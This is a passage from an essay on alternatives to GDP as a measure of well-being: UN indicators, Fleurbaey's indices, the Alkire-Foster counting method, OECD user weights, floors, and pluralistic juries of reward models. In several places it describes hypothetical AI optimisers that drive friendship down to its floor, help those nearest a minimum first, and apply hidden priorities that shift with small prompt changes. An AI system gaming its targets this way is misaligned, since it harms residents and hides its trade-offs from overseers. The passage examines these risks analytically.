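| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
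| Current well-being | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, loneliness, time spent on unpaid care |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Environmental assets, trust in other people |

The list covers much that the Human Development Index leaves out, including the hours the woman in Birch spends looking after her father. But more unpaid care could mean people are free to look after their parents, or that they have had to leave jobs they wanted. A reader can find out which. An AI system told to improve the unpaid care indicator would first need somebody to decide whether the hours should go up or down.

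The 31 indicators still leave out political freedom. The two on human rights cover discrimination and partner violence against women, so a government could close every newspaper without directly changing any of the 31. The group writes that some violations, such as torture, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics" and need other kinds of monitoring. It also reports that many people it consulted warned against politically sensitive indicators, which is a much less principled reason to omit something.

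The group thinks dashboards are good at showing where a country does badly. But when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall. GDP is also influential partly because it is one number that people can easily compare. The group therefore recommends publishing a few headline numbers beside GDP, and argues that having to choose weights would make priorities explicit. Its members could not agree on any such number, so they described two possibilities.

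The first starts with household income per person and adjusts it for inequality. The adjustment would raise the figure for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lower it for less equal ones. For example, income could be multiplied by (1 − Gini) ÷ (1 − reference Gini), with a reference of 0.35. A country with an income of $20,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.45 would fall to about $16,900. One with $18,000 and a Gini of 0.30 would rise to about $19,400 and overtake it. The group lists several measures that could replace the Gini, such as the income share of the richest 1 percent, and some of them might not reverse the two countries' order.

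The second makes further deductions when a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median, in health, environmental quality or other dimensions. The weights would come from estimates of people's preferences, which researchers have for life expectancy but still lack for some of the other dimensions. If countries got no credit for exceeding the benchmark, an extra year of life in a country already above it would add nothing to the score.

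The group calls equal weights, which the UN's own Human Development Index uses, transparent and easy to communicate but "essentially arbitrary". It also finds faults in weights based on statistical patterns or consultation, much as Decancq and Lugo did.

Governments haven't agreed either. According to the United Nations (2026), more than 160 submissions informed a paper sent to member states on 4 September. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some a few, and others a single composite index. The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, with a plan to work towards negotiating a General Assembly resolution.

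Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed 13 responses to the report and found that the most common recommendation was to develop at least one headline indicator. United Nations University explains this support by arguing that a scattered set of indicators tends to become a secondary priority and fails to steer decisions. IISD reports that George Gray Molina of UNDP has suggested that a single index could evolve later.

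A single score can be useful in a political argument. *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* (Brosio and Giovannini, 2026) disputes the idea that Europe is falling behind. Between 2010 and 2023, GDP per person grew by 25 percent in the United States and 17 percent in the European Union, but a well-being index rose by 1.2 points in the United States and 9.5 in the EU. It would be hard to make this argument so briefly with 31 indicators. But the European Commission's research service built the index, and one of the article's two writers co-authored the study behind it, so an American reader could reasonably ask whether different weights would change the comparison.

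The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 measures that the office publishes every year and seven headline measures that it publishes every quarter. This is a compromise that highlights a few measures without combining things as different as loneliness and income into one score. The choice of those seven still influences what ministers and journalists will notice, because the office updates the other 52 only once a year.

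### One index for each school of thought

Marc Fleurbaey, who advised the UN group on dashboards and headline indicators, accepts in his own proposal that people will go on disagreeing about what makes a society good. In January 2026 he proposed that every "reasonable" school of social ethics should have an index that describes society as that school sees it. Each index would come with a dashboard that breaks it into parts, such as average well-being, inequality and the contribution of health. An egalitarian who saw her index fall could then find out whether lower wages or shorter lives had caused it.

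Fleurbaey names four main schools, which can disagree about the villages of Hazel and Oak. Hazel's three residents have well-being of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and Oak's have 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose the residents at 0.4 and 0.5 in Hazel grew up poor, as did those at 0.2 and 0.9 in Oak. Suppose also that the most heavily taxed resident keeps 60 percent of their earnings in Hazel and 85 percent in Oak. For simplicity, the first three schools use the same well-being figures here, although Fleurbaey would let them measure well-being differently.

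| School | What its index records | Hazel | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Well-being of the worst-off person | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Utilitarian | Total well-being | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Meritocratic | Average well-being in the worst-off background group | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Libertarian | Smallest share of earnings that anyone keeps | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The meritocratic index replaces each person's well-being with the average for people from the same background. Oak's poorest resident therefore counts as 0.55, because someone else who grew up poor has done very well. The index treats the difference between these two people as their own responsibility.

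Three of the four schools of thought prefer Oak. If Birch's council let the schools vote, the result would depend on how many schools it counted. Fleurbaey groups prioritarians with egalitarians, and supporters of the capability approach with meritocrats, because their measures are similar. But prioritarians with an inequality aversion of 2 would rank Hazel above Oak, and so would followers of Martha Nussbaum who wanted everyone to reach at least 0.4. If each of these two groups had its own index, the vote would be tied at three to three.

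Somebody also has to decide which schools are reasonable. Fleurbaey excludes views that contradict themselves and views that depend on principles such as racism or sexism. Few people would object to that, but his list of schools includes no religious one. A statistical office would have to decide whether the Christian account of flourishing that Skytland and colleagues used should have its own index.

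Members of the same school also disagree with each other. A utilitarian index could use average life satisfaction, which is cheap to collect. Fleurbaey cites work by the economists Claudia Senik and Alberto Prati, who found that people's current satisfaction scores stay flat for years even though the same people, looking back, say their lives have improved. If statisticians used the remembered improvements instead, American life satisfaction would rise over time much as GDP does.

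The proposal is probably the fairest of the alternatives for informing the public. A newspaper could report that a tax reform made Birch better by egalitarian standards and worse by libertarian ones, and readers could argue about which standard to accept. But an official or an AI system with one grant to award would still need a rule for when the indices disagree.

### Counting people below a minimum

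In a composite score, gains at the top can offset losses at the bottom. Sabina Alkire and James Foster's counting method considers only whether people reach a minimum. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, recommend it for the UN's new framework. Statisticians set a minimum for each indicator and record who falls below it. A person counts as poor if the weights of their shortfalls add up to at least a cutoff. The index is the share of people who are poor, multiplied by the average share of shortfalls that poor people have.

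This can distinguish between two hypothetical villages, Cedar and Elm, which the inequality-adjusted Human Development Index can't. In Cedar, one resident scores 0.8 on both health and income, and the other scores 0.2 on both. In Elm, one resident scores 0.8 on health and 0.2 on income, and the other has the reverse. The minimum is 0.5, and health and income have equal weight.

| Who counts as poor | Cedar | Elm |
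|---|---|---|
| Anyone below both minimums | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Anyone below either minimum | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | 1 × ½ = 0.5 |

Cedar has a poor resident and Elm has none under the stricter definition, but the villages tie under the looser one. The cutoff therefore determines whether the index reflects that Cedar's hardships fall on the same person.

More than 50 national statistics offices have adopted official poverty indices of this kind. Bhutan has adapted the method to measure Gross National Happiness, using 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains. Its index classes people who reach the minimum in less than half of the indicators, by weight, as unhappy, and those who reach it in at least 77 percent as deeply happy. A monk with almost no income can therefore count as deeply happy. This answers a common complaint about composite scores, which usually give full marks only to someone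 who has the most of everything. But the index doesn't distinguish people who chose to go without schooling from those who never had the chance.

Minimums have another advantage in a system run by AI. Once everyone reached them, the poverty index could fall no further, so it would give a system trying to reduce it no reason to drain Birch's groundwater for still higher incomes. Alkire, Evans and Foster ask that optimising a measure should not force a society to exhaust the planet's resources. They conclude that counting measures meet all eight of their criteria, but they chose the criteria, and two of them invented the method. Their evidence on the resource criterion is also thin because, as they acknowledge, nobody has checked whether the minimums are compatible with the planet's limits.

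The same minimums would give the system bad incentives while some people were still below them. Raising the income of Cedar's poor resident from 0.2 to 0.4 would leave the index unchanged, while raising somebody else's from 0.49 to 0.50 could count in full. A system with a fixed budget would therefore help the people closest to the minimum first and the worst off last. Under the stricter definition in Cedar, it could also record the end of poverty by curing the poor resident's illness, without raising that resident's income.

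Martin Ravallion objected to the method as soon as UNDP adopted a version of it. The method requires health and income data for the same household, so the data must come from a single survey. Ravallion (2010), in *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, pointed out that better data existed for almost every indicator, but in different surveys. He also expected the index to respond poorly to recessions, because the possessions it records change slowly. He preferred to measure each kind of poverty with the best data available and let each country settle the trade-offs openly, rather than add what he called "apples and oranges" without a price.

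His objection to the weights applies to any counting index, as he showed by comparing a child's death with a list of household goods. He has a weaker case against the data, because we can't distinguish Cedar from Elm using separate surveys.

### Letting users choose the weights

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tried to avoid choosing weights by asking the public to choose them. Its Better Life Index, which began in 2011, covers 11 topics, including housing, income, health and safety. Visitors to the website rate the importance of each topic from 0 to 5. The site divides each rating by the sum of the visitor's ratings to get a weight, then ranks the countries with that visitor's weights.

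The OECD still chooses the topics, the indicators, the scales and the range of ratings. With the original scales for Alder and Birch, equal ratings make a year of life worth $1,667. A resident who rated health 5 and income 1 would raise that to $8,333, and one who did the opposite would lower it to $333. Someone who thought a year was worth $20,000 could go above $8,333 only by giving income no weight.

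In 2018 the OECD researchers Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto analysed weights from nearly 130,000 users. Users in OECD countries gave the most weight to health, education and life satisfaction. Men gave more weight to income than women did, while women gave more to community and work-life balance. Older users gave more weight to health and safety than younger users did. Even a sample this large can't represent a whole population, because the users chose to visit the site and share their answers.

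The study also found that people tended to give more weight to the parts of life they were already satisfied with. A government that adopted these weights might therefore put too little into what its citizens lacked. The pattern could also arise because people work harder for what they care about, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Jérôme Kasparian and Antoine Rolland reported in 2012 that each of 16 countries could rank first under some set of weights, but that the weights did not affect most comparisons between two countries.

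The index works well for someone deciding where to live, because each visitor can have a different answer, but Birch's residents have to share one answer about the plant. Suppose one resident's ratings imply a price of $8,333 for a lost year of life and another's imply $333. Averaging their weights gives $1,667, but averaging their prices gives $4,333. The plant offers $2,000, so it would pass by the first method and fail by the second. Even after asking everyone for their weights, the town would be leaving the decision to whoever wrote the averaging formula.

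### Keeping several objectives apart

Engineers often face competing goals, such as making a car both light and strong. Multi-objective optimisation lets them postpone deciding how much each goal matters. The computer discards an option if another does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The remaining options are called the Pareto front.

| Project | Change in average income | Change in life expectancy |
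|---|---|---|
| Polluting plant | +$2,000 | −1 year |
| New road | +$800 | None |
| Training scheme | +$500 | +0.1 years |
| Clinic | −$300 | +0.6 years |
| Clean-air rule | −$500 | +0.5 years |

The clinic is better than the clean-air rule on both measures, so the computer removes the rule and keeps the other four options. Residents could accept this however much money they think a year of life is worth, unless they care about something the table doesn't include, such as whether people with weak lungs benefit.

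A weighted score would rank the plant first if a year of life were worth less than $1,200, the road first between $1,200 and about $1,833, and the clinic first above that. No weighting would rank the training scheme first, although it is the only project that raises both income and life expectancy. The scheme would beat the road only if a year of life were worth at least $3,000, and at that value the clinic would score higher still. If the council saw all four projects, it could consider the scheme as a moderate option.

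The method works much less well with many goals. Among 1,000 projects whose effects on different indicators are unrelated, only about seven would remain on average if the computer used two indicators. With the UN's 31 indicators, the chance that it could discard even one project would be less than 1 in 2,000. Real indicators often move together, so the method would do somewhat better, but the council could still get back a list almost as long as the one it started with.

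Some software picks the option on the list that is closest to an imaginary ideal that is best on every count. To measure closeness, a programmer has to decide how many dollars count as much as one year of life, which again puts a price on that year. Otherwise somebody has to choose from the list, as policymakers did with the rules for allocating donated livers. This works well for a few large decisions a year, but a system making thousands of decisions a day needs a rule for choosing among the options on the list.

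### Setting minimum floors

The instruction could include floors, which are minimums the system must not go below, even for gains elsewhere. Ruan and colleagues want a floor for every important dimension of flourishing, and Nussbaum's list of capabilities is in effect a list of floors. In the earlier model of Birch, the score counted income and health but not friendship. Adding a floor of 6 for friendship prevented most of the harm.

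An optimiser treats a floor as a target. Friendship in Birch began at 10, and the system would reduce it to exactly 6, because friendship above the floor added nothing to its objective. The people who chose 6 as the lowest tolerable level may not have intended the town to end up there.

A floor also implies a rate of trade-off between values. In the model, reaching level s in any dimension takes s² of the town's 162 units of resources, so with friendship at 6, income and health can each reach about 7.9. Raising the floor slightly would lower income and health by a combined 6 ÷ 7.9, or about 0.76 points, for each extra point of friendship. Economists call this rate a shadow price. By stopping at 6, the council rejects that trade. Residents who value all three equally would accept it and keep raising the floor until the rate reached 1, at a friendship level of about 7.3.

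Sometimes the town doesn't have enough resources to meet all its floors. Floors of 8 for income, health and friendship would take 3 × 64 = 192 units, but Birch has only 162. The council would have to choose which floor to relax first, or let the system decide. Uncertainty causes a similar problem, because almost any policy has some chance of pushing somebody below a floor. A rule that allows no risk would forbid nearly everything, so somebody has to choose an acceptable level of risk, such as 1 percent, and justify it.

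A floor on an average doesn't protect every person. If Birch's floor applied to average friendship, the system could meet it while some residents had nobody to talk to. Protecting each resident would require information about each resident, which some people would rather not give to an AI system. The counting method requires this information too.

Even with these problems, a floor is often easier to defend in public than a weight. People who can't agree on the dollar value of a year of life may agree that nobody should lack clean water. The system would still need another way to choose among the policies that meet every floor.

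### Juries of reward models

Pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI that reflects different people's values, can offer an alternative to a single score by letting models of different people vote. In ordinary preference training, developers pool everyone's answers into one reward model, which in effect applies a voting rule called the Borda count, though nobody chose it. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes modeling people separately and combining their views by a rule that outsiders can inspect.

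The method has three stages. Developers first use many people's comparisons to learn a small set of basic reward functions, such as one that favours care and one that favours loyalty. Each person then needs only a short list of weights on those functions, which may be negative:

person's reward = w₁ × first function + w₂ × second function + …

In the second stage, a language model proposes several answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As people's values change, developers can ask new participants a few questions and add their models to the pool without having to relearn the basic functions. Earlier research that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights.

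Freedman worries most that AI will preserve the values of the time when it was trained. If researchers had built a widely used AI in 1956 and aligned it with the values of the day, people now would find it repressive and might still be living with its effects. Retraining a large model whenever values change would be expensive, so developers would be tempted to put it off.

Freedman tested the method on a large change in values by simulating people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who differed in how much they valued care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Juries of 30 chose among numbered answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Plurality counts only first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Copeland's method picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head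 contests. The table shows which answer on gender equality won most often across 200 random juries of each kind.

| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20th century | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 21st century | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal mix of all three | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

When the jurors all came from one century, all the voting rules elected the same answer. With the mixed jury, two rules elected the 16th century's favourite answer and two elected the 20th century's. The same happened on the marriage question. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn, since the mixed jury's usual winner on gender equality won in only 55 to 67 percent of the random draws.

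Freedman wrote the simulated people's values by hand, so the experiment can't show how often real juries would split like this. But it shows that the voting rule matters most when people disagree most, which is when a town would most want a jury. Freedman prefers instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't affect the outcome, and language models tend to produce near-copies. That is a good technical reason, but instant runoff also happens to favour the 16th century in both disputed cases.

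Whoever runs the system picks the jury, the candidate answers and the voting rule. Freedman presents this control as an advantage, because operators can adjust the system and outsiders can check what they did. In Birch, where one resident in twenty has a lung disease, about one in five random juries of 30 would include nobody with the disease. The council could reserve seats for residents who have it, but would then have to decide how many. The language model would also affect the result, because the jury can't vote for an answer the model never generated.

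Drawing the jury from fewer recent periods keeps it more current but leaves it with fewer members, so it may represent the population less well. Freedman proves that if the population's values move by at most δ in each period and the jury comes from the last ω periods, old jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ ÷ 2 to the gap between the jury's values and the population's. A jury drawn from the last five years can therefore lag by up to two years' worth of change.

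The proof covers only values that the original functions can express. Suppose the first participants gave no thought to caged hens, and none of the functions concerned animals. If most people later came to care about hens, the new jurors' models could not reflect that in their votes, however often developers updated them. Amartya Sen's objection to a fixed list of capabilities applies here, because the method lets people revise their weights but not the list of things they can weigh. Developers could relearn the functions from time to time, but the method was designed to avoid that expense.

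### When an AI reads the dashboard

A jury at least has a voting rule that people can look up. The main complaint about dashboards is that they have no rule for combining their measures, so whoever makes the decision also weights the measures, and nobody can see how. Fleurbaey makes this complaint on the grounds that consistent decisions imply a ranking.

The complaint that a dashboard hides trade-offs is only partly right when human officials use it. A minister who approves a factory after looking at 31 indicators may never say how they weighed jobs against clean air, but the dashboard doesn't stop them from giving reasons. Officials also weigh values differently, so one minister's neglect of clean air affects one department and usually ends with their term.

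If an AI system made the decisions, its engineers might give it the 31 indicators and tell it to improve people's lives in a balanced way. The system would have to decide what "balanced" meant in each case, using whatever it had picked up in training. The same hidden priorities could then apply to every town at once. A small change to the instructions could alter those priorities, as limiting explanations to one sentence did in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Such a change would happen without the council's approval, and perhaps without its knowledge.

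Old data would make this worse. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reports average delays of two to four years for several of its indicators. An AI system that acted every day could not wait that long to learn whether loneliness had risen, so it would have to judge its decisions by its own predictions of their effects.

An AI system is easier to examine than a minister in one respect, because Birch's council could have its system decide 10,000 imaginary cases in an afternoon. The council could describe a plant that shortens lives by a year, raise the income on offer from $500 to $10,000 and record the income at which the system switches from refusing to accepting. It could then repeat the test with a different town, a different order of facts or an added sentence about residents with weak lungs.

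Thirty-one indicators make 465 pairs to test. If the system were consistent and its rates of exchange stayed the same from case to case, the council could work out all 465 rates from 30 of them. Where the tested rates contradicted one another, the council would know that the system's priorities depended on the description of the case. The council would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

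The council could print the results beside the dashboard, so that residents could see roughly how much income the system had been treating as worth a year of life. If residents found the figure too low, they could raise it and tell the system to apply the new figure everywhere. They would then have a composite score again, but this time they would have seen how it trades income against years of life before agreeing to it.
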